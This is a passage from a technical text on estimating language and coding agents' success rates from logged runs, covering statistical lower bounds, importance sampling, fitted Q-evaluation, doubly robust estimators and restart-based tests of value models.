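Divergence is a fault of one training method, and a better method might avoid it. But Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that in some environments every method needs at least on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value, where H is the number of steps in an episode. This is true even though the value of every policy in these environments is a weighted sum of d known features and the data cover all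 feature directions as evenly as possible.

With 20 features and 20 steps, that is 10²⁰ samples, although the environment has only 11 states per step. The data always cover all but one of these states. The missing state's features are the sum of the other ten states' features, divided by √10. If those ten states all have the same value under an action, linearity makes the missing state's value √10 times as large. One action in each of the ten states leads to the missing state of the next step, so the factor applies again at every step.

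Over 20 steps, the factors multiply to 10¹⁰. The policy's value from the missing starting state is 0 if the average final reward in the states in the data is 0, and 1 if that average is 10⁻¹⁰. Telling these cases apart requires detecting a bias of 10⁻¹⁰ in rewards of plus or minus 1, which takes about 10²⁰ observations.

C_lin is 20 at every step of this example, but C is infinite because the evaluated policy visits states that are missing from the data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that a small C doesn't solve the problem either. In their environments, C is at most 16 and the model class contains only two functions, one of which is correct, but any method still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

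Their proof uses a large set of middle states that all look alike to the model. The policy can reach only some of them, but the data include all of them equally often. There are two possible worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle states the policy can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a pass from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Passes among all middle states in the data | 1/8 | 1/8 |

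The policy's value is twice as high in World 2, but passes are equally common in both data sets. The unreachable states lead either to failure or to an ending whose reward is missing from the data, and each of these outcomes is also equally common in both data sets. Seeing the same middle state several times would help tell the worlds apart, because only reachable states ever lead to a pass, but the two data sets look the same when each state appears only once. With 10²⁰ states, the proof rules out reliable estimates of the policy's value from fewer than about 230,000 sampled steps.

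These samples are separate steps, some from states that no policy could reach, whereas an evaluator has complete runs. Jia and colleagues prove that complete runs from a single policy don't remove the problem in the worst case. In their environments, C grows only with the cube of the horizon, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially.

The difficulty comes from states that have the same estimated values but lead to different states. If neither the model class nor the data can distinguish them, a method can do no better than merge them. In the example behind the proof, the evaluated policy soon leaves a group of states for good. Merging mixes in transitions from states that the policy no longer visits, so the merged version predicts that the policy will probably stay in the group. The method therefore needs data from the group at later steps, when the policy has already left it. The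 dataset contains very little of this, because the group's share of the data roughly halves at each step.

The researchers designed these worst cases to defeat every method. The cases show that an evaluator can't infer a value model's accuracy for a changed agent from good features and a favorable coverage number. They don't show that a typical value model for a coding agent will fail, and they don't apply to an agent evaluated on its own runs, whose success rate is the average outcome.

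### What the positive results assume

With completeness and a finite C, the required data no longer grow exponentially with the horizon. Jiang and Xie give a short proof. As in the previous section, Bellman residuals add up, so the error in the estimated starting value equals their average over the evaluated policy's visits, multiplied by the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The typical residual over those visits is at most √C times the typical residual over the data. Finally, completeness makes it possible to estimate and minimize the residual on the data. The measured one-step error includes randomness from the next state, such as the 0.03 in the Django example, and a method can subtract it only if it can represent the average label. The resulting bound is:

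error ≲ Vmax/(1 − γ) × √( C log(|F|/δ) / n )

Vmax is the largest possible return, |F| is the number of functions in the class, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of sampled steps. Quadrupling C therefore requires four times as much data to keep the same bound.

The dependence on the horizon can be mild. *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation* (Wang, Qi and Wong, 2024) assumes completeness and proves that the main part of this method's error is of order T^1.5/√n for n runs of T steps. It falls to T/√n if the ratios between the two policies' visits are also smooth enough for the model's features to represent. Going from 25 to 100 steps multiplies this part of the error by 8 in the first case and by 4 in the second. In the construction by Wang, Foster and Kakade, with 20 features, the same change multiplies the required data by 10⁷⁵.

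*Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an error bound with almost no dependence on the horizon when the total reward is at most 1, as in a pass/fail task. The bound is about √(1/(K × d_m)), where K is the number of runs and d_m is the probability of visiting the rarest combination of state and action. It assumes that transitions work the same way at every step, and that there are either a limited number of states or linear features whose behaviour a few anchor states determine. For a language agent with a separate state for every prefix, d_m shrinks as the horizon grows, so the bound depends on the horizon again. With 10²⁰ prefixes, d_m is at most 10⁻²⁰, and the bound is useless for any realistic number of runs.

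Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, avoid requiring completeness by replacing C_lin with a stricter measure. They analyse a standard method that solves directly for the feature weights at which estimates and one-step labels agree on average. Their measure uses B, the best linear prediction of the next step's features from the current ones. They apply B repeatedly to the average starting features, take a discounted average of the results, and substitute this average for φ̄ in the formula for C_lin. With enough data, the error is proportional to the square root of this measure divided by the number of samples.

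If completeness holds, B predicts the average next features exactly and the new measure equals C_lin. Without completeness, the two can differ greatly. In the example with 11 states per step, a linear prediction fitted to the data makes the features √10 times larger at each step, while the real ones stay the same size. After 20 steps the predicted features are ten billion times too large, an error that the new measure reflects and C_lin does not. When the features sort states into groups, the new measure becomes a version of the coverage that Jia and colleagues define for merged states.

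| Work | Assumption about the model | Assumption about the data | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Foster and Kakade | Every policy's value is linear | All feature directions covered | Exponential in horizon |
| Foster and colleagues | True value is in the class | C at most 16 | At least the cube root of the number of states |
| Jia and colleagues | True value is in the class | C of order H³, complete runs | Exponential in horizon |
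| Jiang and Xie | Completeness | C or C_lin small | Proportional to coverage, polynomial in horizon |
| Wang, Qi and Wong | Completeness | Feature directions covered | T³ or T² |
| Ren and colleagues | Few states, or anchor states | Every state or anchor visited | Proportional to 1/d_m |
| Amortila and colleagues | Evaluated policy's value is linear | New coverage measure small | Proportional to that measure |

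The first three results assume realizability and a standard form of coverage. The others add completeness, limit the structure of the environment, or require coverage that accounts for how the model's errors spread. Foster and colleagues mention one more exception, which is that realizability and a finite C for all policies are enough if every action has a single possible result.

### What shared representations do for language agents

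A value model built on a language model turns each prefix into a vector of features, often with a linear layer on top. These vectors make new prefixes comparable to stored ones. Two runs that find the same bug with different commands can end up with similar vectors, so what the model learned from one applies to the other. Coverage in feature space can therefore be good even when no text repeats.

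However, similar vectors don't guarantee similar chances of success. Suppose the features record that the agent ran tests and that they passed, but not which tests it ran. Half of the old agent's runs at this point used the full test suite and have a value of 0.8. The other half used one test that the agent wrote itself and have a value of 0.2. The model estimates 0.5 for all of them, which is right on average. If a changed agent uses the full suite 90% of the time and otherwise behaves the same, its average value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, but the model still estimates 0.5.

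At this point C is only 1.8, and C_lin is 1 because the features haven't changed. Realizability fails because the model can't represent the two different values. Checking the average estimate against the old agent's held-out runs wouldn't reveal this, because half of them pass. A model that kept the missing detail would have a lower loss on those runs, but a developer has to think of trying one.

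Keeping every detail doesn't work either, because then no two prefixes are comparable. The features have to discard wording and keep whatever affects the outcome, which may be a single character in a patch. The linear theory applies most directly if the language model stays fixed and only the last layer learns. When training also changes the features, a developer has even less reason to assume completeness, and should therefore measure on real runs how well a value model transfers to unseen models and scaffolds.

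### Identical transcripts on different environments

Even a model that used every character of the prefix could miss something that affects the outcome, because identical transcripts can come from environments with different files, servers or user intentions. Suppose an agent has changed a function, and in half of the repositories a file it hasn't opened still depends on the old behaviour. If the chance of success is 0.9 without such a file and 0.3 with one, the correct value for the transcript is 0.6. That differs by 0.3 from the chance of success in either kind of repository, and more training runs won't reduce the gap.

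The exception for actions with a single possible result also doesn't apply when some of the state is hidden. For example, opening a given file may have many possible results based on the transcript alone, even though the contents of the disk determine which one occurs.

This does no harm to an average over many runs as long as the mix of hidden states stays the same. But the mix can change without any visible change in the prefixes. Suppose an agent's task succeeds if a booking server accepts its request, and the server accepted 90% of requests when the training runs were collected but accepts only 50% now. The prefixes that end just before the request still look the same, so C computed from them is still 1, but their value has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5.

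If each run were stored with its software versions, server status and a snapshot of the files, a value model could use facts that the agent can't see, and an evaluator could notice when the environment has changed. A user's unstated intention is harder to record. Two people may ask an agent to shorten a report when one wants light editing and the other wants a one-page summary. The transcript may not show the difference until one of them rejects the result.

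## Estimating a new agent's performance from an old agent's runs

Suppose a developer has 200 runs of a coding agent, retrains the model inside it, and wants to estimate the new version's success rate without running it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The stored runs show only what followed the old agent's actions, so the developer has to correct for the different actions the new agent would take. Existing methods reweight the stored outcomes, train a value model for the new agent on the old runs, or do both.

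### Reweighting the old runs

Importance sampling gives more weight to runs that the new agent is more likely to produce. The probability of a run is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The environment's part is the same for both agents and cancels in the ratio:

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

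In the Django example, the old agent searches broadly in a quarter of its runs and passes 70% of those. If the new agent always searches broadly and otherwise behaves the same, each broad run gets the weight 1/0.25 = 4 and each narrow run gets 0. About 50 of 200 runs are broad and 35 of those pass, so the estimate is 4 × 35/200 = 0.7, which is correct. The method is unbiased if the old agent has some chance of taking any action the new one might take and the developer knows both agents' action probabilities.

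Multiplying the ratios over a long run can distort the estimate. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800. If that run passes, it alone adds about 69 to the average over 200 runs, which should be at most 1.

The weights can make the estimate unreliable even though few runs have a ratio above 1 at every step. Suppose the old agent chooses between two options with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the new agent prefers one of them. The last column divides 200 by the average squared weight, which is a common approximation to the number of fresh runs that would give as much information.

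| New agent's choice probabilities | Weight of a typical old run | Average squared weight | Fresh runs that 200 old runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.6 | 2.7 | 74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 50 | 4 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0000006 | 5 billion | Far less than 1 |

The average weight is exactly 1 in every row, but in the last row almost all of that average comes from runs so rare that a sample of 200 will usually include none of them. The estimate in that row will therefore usually be close to zero, whatever the new agent's success rate.

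A language agent makes far more than 100 choices in a 100-step run, because each step contains many tokens. If a step has 200 tokens, and at only one in ten the old agent's even choice between two options becomes 55% and 45% under the new agent, the run has 2,000 such choices. The average squared weight is then about 400 million.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. This introduces some bias but keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. If one run has nearly all the weight, the estimate will still be close to that run's outcome, whatever the other runs' outcomes were.

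### Likelihood ratios between real agent versions

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured how much this training changes an agent. For each complete response in a run, including its reasoning, they subtracted the base model's natural log probability from the trained model's, then added up the differences across the run. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with a limit of 50 turns, the total was about 228 for successful runs of the trained model and about 26 for successful runs of the base model.

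A log ratio of 228 means that the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the base model to produce the run. Because these ratios average 1 over the base model's runs, at most one in 10⁹⁹ of those runs can have a ratio that large. A developer who had only the base model's runs would therefore have no examples of how the trained model typically succeeds.

An average log weight of 26 corresponds to a weight of about 2 × 10¹¹, which is too large for a correct importance weight. Over all the old runs, the weight times the outcome must average to the new agent's success rate, which is at most 1. Successful base runs could therefore have that average only if the base model succeeded less than once in 10¹¹ attempts.

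The sampling settings probably explain the discrepancy. Zhu and colleagues ran their evaluations at temperature 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability. If they computed the ratios from the models' unadjusted probabilities, the ratios are for different policies from the ones that ran. A developer using importance sampling has to record probabilities after all such adjustments.

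Differences in length don't explain the gap between the two sets of runs. When Zhu and colleagues paired runs on the same task whose token counts differed by at most 10%, the average log ratios still differed by 186 on Terminal-Bench and by 806 on BFCL, a benchmark for tool use. The trained model's individual actions were fairly typical under the base model, with an average negative log-likelihood of 12.2, compared with 10.3 for the base model's own actions, but small differences in each response add up over a run.

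The developer often can't compute the ratios, because many models behind commercial interfaces don't reveal their probabilities (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026, *OTROPE*). If the old agent always picks its most likely token, every other action has a probability of zero, so its runs contain no evidence about what happens when a new agent takes one of those actions.

The scaffold can also change an action before executing it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a household task in which the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." and the scaffold sent the agent to a cabinet because that command was unavailable. The probability of the executed action is the sum of the probabilities of every text the scaffold would have turned into it, which is impractical to calculate.

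Importance sampling is more practical when a change affects only a few choices with known or easily estimated probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) models only two decisions per turn, about tools and style. It caps the importance ratios at 50, and at most 0.29% of them reached the cap. But the study evaluates each turn separately and does not claim to give an unbiased value for whole conversations.

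### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these ratios by training an action-value model for the new agent on the old agent's steps. Wang and colleagues describe a version that works backwards from the end of the episode. For a pass/fail task, it goes as follows:

1. Split each old run into steps, each with a prefix sₜ, an action aₜ, a reward rₜ and the next prefix sₜ₊₁. The reward is the outcome at the last step and 0 before it.
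2. At each stored prefix, ask the new agent what it would do, without executing the action.
3. Train a model to predict the outcome from the last prefix and the old agent's last action.
4. Go back one step. Label each stored action with rₜ plus the average of the later model's estimates Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) over the new agent's actions a′.
5. Train a model on these labels, then repeat steps 4 and 5 until the start of the episode.
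6. Average the first model's estimates over the starting prefixes and the new agent's first actions.

In the Django example, the model learns from the old runs that broad searches have a value of 0.7 and narrow ones 0.3. The new agent always searches broadly, so the label for the step before the search is 0.7.

Step 2 takes more compute for a language agent than for a small robot controller. Asking the new agent for one action at each of up to 20,000 prefixes takes as many model calls as running it on 200 tasks. The developer avoids tool calls, grading and side effects, but saves little model compute unless a sample of the prefixes is enough.

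The new agent may also propose actions that the old agent never took, and step 4 then copies any error in the estimates for those actions into earlier labels. Wang and colleagues show that, for models that are linear in their features, the final estimate equals a weighted average of the logged rewards. The weights approximate how much more often the new agent reaches each situation than the old agent did, so the method still corrects for the change of agent, but only as far as the features can represent that change.

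### Combining weights with a value model

The doubly robust estimator starts with the value model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. In the undiscounted form of the formula given by Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, each run contributes:

V(s₀) + Σₜ w₀:ₜ [ rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here w₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios for steps 0 through t, V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the new agent's actions, and V is 0 after the run ends. The estimate is the average over all runs.

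If the value model is right, Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals the average of rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), so each bracketed term averages to zero. Multiplying it by a wrong weight still gives zero on average, which leaves the correct starting value.

If the weights are correct, the weighted sum has the same average as the unweighted sum would have over the new agent's own runs. In those runs, Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals V(sₜ) on average, so each bracket equals rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) on average. Adding the brackets cancels every V except −V(s₀), which cancels the prediction V(s₀) at the start of the estimate. Only the rewards remain, and their average is the new agent's true value, no matter how inaccurate the model is.

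Suppose the model in the Django example gives broad searches a value of 0.5 when the true value is 0.7, so its prediction for the new agent is 0.5. Broad searches make up a quarter of the old runs, have a weight of 4 and score 0.2 above the prediction on average. The correction is therefore 0.25 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.7. If the model is correct but the weight is wrongly set to 2, the correction is zero and the estimate is still 0.7. If both are wrong, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

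This protection is weak in practice for long runs because the corrections contain the same unstable products. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, doubly robust estimates reached a magnitude of about 6 × 10²⁰. Xiang and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which nearly all the weights are close to zero and the correction disappears. The estimate is then just the value model's prediction, including its errors.

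### The curse of horizon

Researchers call this deterioration with episode length the curse of horizon. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that it can limit any estimator. If what happens next can depend on the whole history, no estimator can be reliable in general over an endless horizon unless the discount factor shrinks later rewards faster than the largest weights grow. With a discount factor of 0.99, those weights can grow by only about 1% per step.

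Double reinforcement learning avoids the curse of horizon under two assumptions. The first is that the environment is Markov, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. If a robot is in a certain room, for example, it doesn't matter which route it took there. The second is that the environment's rules stay the same over time. The method then replaces the long product of action ratios with the ratio of how often the two agents visit a state, multiplied by the action ratio for the current step.

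Like the doubly robust estimator, the method gives the right answer with enough data if either the value model or the ratios are right. Because every step is evidence about the same rules, its squared error can fall with the total number of steps, so 200 runs of 100 steps count more like 20,000 observations than 200. The method also requires that the visit ratios have a fixed limit and that the influence of the starting point gradually fades.

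This method doesn't help with a language agent that acts on its whole history. Treating the prefix as the state satisfies the Markov assumption, but the ratio of how often two agents reach a given prefix is again the product of their action ratios over that prefix, which the method was meant to avoid.

A developer could replace the prefix with a shorter state, such as the current files, the latest test results and the agent's notes. Different runs could then reach the same state, but it would have to contain everything that affects the outcome, including anything in the earlier transcript that influences the agent's next action. An agent that periodically replaces its history with a short summary comes closer to meeting this condition.

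*Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to handle hidden state without using the entire history. Its future-dependent value function assigns a number to the next few observations and actions. The function is chosen so that its average for each hidden state equals that state's true value.

Suppose a task has a value of 0.9 when a server is healthy and 0.3 when it is faulty, and the agent can't see which. The next message is "OK" 80% of the time if the server is healthy and 20% of the time if it is faulty; otherwise it is an error. Assigning 1.1 to "OK" and 0.1 to an error gives the right average in each case, since 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.9 and 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.3. Although 1.1 is not a probability, the average over runs is still correct. If healthy and faulty servers sent "OK" equally often, no pair of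 numbers could give both averages.

The developer doesn't know the hidden states' values, so the method learns the function from a version of the one-step equation that holds on average given the recent history. That history must be enough to distinguish the hidden states. The theory covers agents that act on a few recent observations, so it excludes most language agents. Uehara and colleagues note that using the entire history as the state brings back the curse of horizon for the usual estimators.

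### What comparative tests have found

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, using 10,000 runs of each new policy to find its true value. No method was consistently best. A hybrid of fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation came within 10% of the best result most often, in 30% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q-evaluation alone and 4.7% for the best form of importance sampling.

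Their results also show that differences between the policies can reduce accuracy more than episode length does. When episodes were short and the policies similar, lengthening the episodes made estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. In Enduro, a racing game with 1,000-step episodes, methods based on value or environment models were not convincingly more accurate than using the average score in the old data as the estimate.

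Fu and colleagues' DOPE benchmark (2021) extended such tests to harder control tasks. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that DOPE measures the error in the estimated value separately from the ability to choose a good policy. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) later obtained more accurate results from importance sampling and doubly robust estimation by using more random policies. Simulated robots remain a common test bed, for example in *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which evaluates ten policies of varying ability per task.

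There is little evidence on language agents. A June 2026 study by Liu and colleagues tested the standard methods and a new one on four benchmarks with short episodes, averaging about 14 steps in the WebShop data. Their method trains a world model to simulate the environment's responses, then runs the new agent in that simulation.

To get agents of different quality, the team took one agent and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. At 50%, the log ratios between old and new agents reached 18 to 35, depending on the benchmark. The table shows how well each method ranked the agents across six comparisons, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

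| Method | Average rank correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

Five of the six comparisons ranked only five agents each, so the correlations are very uncertain. Liu and colleagues attribute the positive results for weighted importance sampling to numerical rounding. The test was also unfair to fitted Q-evaluation because the implementation evaluated a different agent from the new one. The agents didn't provide probabilities for all their actions, so the implementation used the highest-valued action instead of the one the new agent would choose.

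An earlier version of that implementation scored about 0.9 in every comparison. Its formula automatically lowered the estimate as the share of random actions rose, so it ranked the agents well without learning anything about them. This is a risk whenever a test uses weakened versions of one agent.

The world model ranked agents well, but its estimates were far from their true scores:

| Benchmark | True score, no random actions | Estimate | True score, all actions random | Estimate |
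|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

In ALFWorld, the second agent's estimate fell by only 0.014 as its true success rate fell from 25% to zero. This is probably partly because the procedure records the highest predicted score in each simulated run, which favours estimates that are too high by chance.

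### Ranking versions and stating a success rate

Ranking is easier because errors that two versions share cancel in the comparison. Similar versions also take many of the same actions, so more of the old runs remain relevant to both. But developers often need to distinguish versions that differ by two or three points, which is much harder than distinguishing a version from an agent that acts at random. Liu and colleagues' results don't show whether any of the methods can rank such close versions.

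A developer who can compute the weights can check whether the old runs are relevant before trusting an estimate. The weights should average about 1. An average far below 1 suggests that the new agent's typical runs are missing, as with the 75% and 25% choices above. The developer can also calculate how many fresh runs the old ones are equivalent to by dividing the square of the weights' sum by the sum of the squared weights. Neither check proves that the estimate is accurate, because a small sample may have missed the runs with very large weights.

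OTROPE suits cases where running the new model is affordable but grading its output is expensive. It gives more weight to the old model's human-rated answers that are closer in meaning to the new model's answers, so it needs no probabilities. An automatic judge scores all the new answers, and OTROPE uses the reweighted human ratings to correct the judge's errors. Xiang and colleagues tested it on single responses rather than agent episodes. Similar meaning may be a poor guide for agents, since Liu and colleagues warn that a general-purpose text encoder can give similar representations to two observations that differ only in a "not", even when they lead to very different results.

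If the agent has changed a lot, a few real runs are more reliable than any of these estimates. At a true success rate of 40%, an estimate from 25 runs on randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, while every world-model estimate in the table was too high by about 30 points or more. At the prices in the first section, those 25 runs would cost about $38 with GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, or $1,200 on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 at its average price. Liu and colleagues suggest using old data to rank the candidates, then running only the best or those hardest to tell apart.

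## Testing the estimates against repeated runs from the same point

The most direct test of a value model is to save the environment at a prefix, run the agent from there many times, and compare the fraction of runs that pass with the estimate. If the model gives 0.6 and the agent passes 9 of 20 runs, the estimate may be too high or the agent may have been unlucky, and more runs would show which.

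### Restarting real coding runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted real coding runs in this way to find where agents fail. Their agent, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B in a minimal scaffold, attempted each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times, with a limit of 100 steps. It passed all eight attempts on 77 tasks and none on 28. Only 21 tasks had between two and six passes. Restarts are most informative on tasks like those 21, because on most of the others a model could predict the outcome well from the task alone.

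To rebuild an earlier state, the team started a fresh copy of the environment and reran the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring differences such as timestamps. They dropped a run at the first mismatch, and 70 of 94 runs replayed without one. The agent then received the recorded history, with nothing added, and continued with only the steps it had left.

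The team ran eight continuations from each of a series of points along a failed run, then ran more where the success rate fell sharply. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, or 15,576 in total for the 47 runs in the study.

Four language models also read the failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. The team tested 95 of the marked steps, and 64 showed no drop in the measured success rate. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, the standard error of the difference can reach 18 percentage points, so the test may have missed some small drops. Even so, the models' judgments of where a run went wrong are a poor substitute for measuring success rates with restarts.

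### Sampling error and cost

The success rate observed across K continuations from one prefix has the standard error given in the first section for K independent runs. The last column of the table gives the highest true value at which all K continuations would still fail 5% of the time.

| Continuations | Standard error at 50% success | Highest plausible value after no passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 points | 31% |
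| 20 | 11 points | 14% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3% |
| 256 | 3 points | 1% |

This noise makes a value model look worse than it is. With 20 continuations from each prefix and a true value of 0.5, even a perfect model's estimate will typically differ from the observed rate by 0.11. To correct for this, an evaluator can subtract p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) from each squared difference, where p̂ is the observed rate and K is the number of continuations per prefix. Averaging the results over all tested prefixes gives an estimate of the model's mean squared error relative to the true values.

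Testing 50 prefixes with 20 continuations each takes 1,000 continuations. At the full-run prices in the first section, these would cost up to $1,500 with GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and up to $48,000 at the average price on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. Continuations are shorter than full runs, but they include the late steps, which are the most expensive. The 200 direct runs in the running example cost only $300, so a restart test makes sense only if the value model will later save many more runs than the test uses.

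The evaluator should draw the prefixes at random from all held-out runs, not just from failures. In the earlier example, a model estimates 0.5 for two equally common kinds of prefix, whose values are 0.8 and 0.2. Prefixes with the lower value account for 80% of the failed runs, so restarts from failed runs alone would succeed 32% of the time. The model's estimate would then appear 18 points too high, although it is right on average across all runs.

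A saved environment also fixes facts that the agent has not seen. In the earlier example of an unopened file that may depend on the changed function, the transcript has a value of 0.6, but restarts from a given saved copy will succeed about 30% or 90% of the time, depending on whether the file does depend on it. Part of the measured error then comes from information missing from the transcript.

### When the environment cannot be saved

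Saving the files is often not enough to restart an agent from the same point. For browser agents, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system that also saves the memory of running programs. The paper compares observations and task scores before and after restoring, but cautions that matching results don't prove the two states are identical. Outside services and events whose timing isn't controlled can still make runs from the restored state differ.

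For a conversational agent, the snapshot in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) contains the dialogue, the agent's working notes, the tools' database and the simulated user's internal state. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves local and remote state and can start several separate branches from one point. When the system rolls the environment back, the agent keeps its memory of failed attempts. This helps the agent recover from mistakes, but in a restart test the evaluator has to restore the agent's history too, or the agent will continue from a different prefix.

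If saving fails, the evaluator can try replaying the recorded actions, as Shen and colleagues did. The results then apply only to runs that can be replayed, because the others may differ from them. In their study, the runs that couldn't be replayed printed values that changed from one execution to the next. Replay is unsafe when actions have lasting effects, such as sending an email or making a payment.

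Without restarts or replay, an evaluator can still test the estimate for the starting prefix by running the agent several times on the same task. For later prefixes, the evaluator can pool held-out runs with similar estimates. If 100 such runs have estimates near 0.4 at step 20, about 40 should pass, with a standard error of 5. This tests the average estimate for the group but could miss errors that cancel within it. It also can't show which of two actions was better at a given prefix, because each stored run took only one of them.

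### What each accuracy measure misses

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimates and the outcomes. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in outcomes the estimates account for:

Brier score = average of (V − z)²

explained variance = 1 − Var(z − V) / Var(z)

An evaluator with repeated runs from the same prefix can replace the single outcome z with the success rate across those runs. The estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of prefixes with an estimate of 0.7 lead to a pass. AUROC measures how often successes score above failures. Ordering accuracy is the share of pairs of alternative actions at the same prefix that the model ranks correctly.

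Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and at one point in each task the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. Depending on the action, the chance of success is 0.9 or 0.7 in an easy task and 0.3 or 0.1 in a hard one. A value model whose estimates depend only on whether the task is easy or hard gives 0.8 after either action in an easy task and 0.2 in a hard one.

| Measure | Task-only model | Perfect model | What it misses |
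|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.15 | How much of the score is luck |
| Explained variance of outcomes | 0.36 | 0.40 | An equal error in every estimate |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | Differences between prefixes with the same estimate |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.85 | Whether the scores are probabilities |
| Ordering accuracy (ties count half) | 50% | 100% | Whether the scores are probabilities |

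The task-only model is close to perfect on every measure except the last. Its explained variance would be 0.90 if measured against true values instead of single outcomes, and it gives exactly the right average success rate, 50%. An agent that always took the better action would pass 60% of the time, but the model can't be used to tell which action is better.

The other measures also have limits. A model that gave 0.5 to every prefix in this example would be perfectly calibrated. Adding 0.2 to every estimate would leave the explained variance unchanged, and halving every estimate would not change the AUROC or the ordering. The Brier score also depends on how often the agent passes. A constant forecast of the success rate scores 0.25 when half the runs pass but 0.0475 when 95% pass, so scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

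### Critics that predict outcomes but misrank actions

Real critics can resemble the task-only model. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained critics for language models that solve mathematics problems, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. Restarting is easy in this setting because the whole state is text, which the model can reread. They ran 256 continuations from each reasoning step and treated the success rate as the true value.

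Across the tasks, the critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which is usually considered good. Yet for most of training, the critic for the largest model picked the best of five possible next steps, sampled from the same point, about as often as chance. Averaging over just nine continuations picked the best step much more reliably.

The averages were also more accurate than the critic. They came within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time, while the critic's share started low and gradually rose to 65%. An average of nine outcomes has a standard error of about 0.17 when the true value is 0.5, so most of these steps must have had true values near 0 or 1.

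Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in interactive agents while developing SCALE, the training method in *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026). Using PPO critics in ALFWorld and WebShop, they sampled several actions from each prefix and ran several continuations after each action. They sorted the prefixes into three groups by the number of steps remaining.

The critics' explained variance was highest near the end of the episode and fell with distance from it. Ordering accuracy also fell, approaching chance for the prefixes farthest from the end. Over training, ordering accuracy improved unsteadily, while the critic's loss fell at first, then rose and fluctuated. A critic that passes a test at one point in training may therefore do worse later.

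Some of this decline could occur even with a perfect critic. If early actions usually change the chance of success only a little, a few continuations from each action often won't show which action is better. Suppose two actions have true success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, and an evaluator runs three continuations from each. When the observed rates differ, the better action has the higher one only 63% of the time, so a perfect critic would match the observed ranking only that often.

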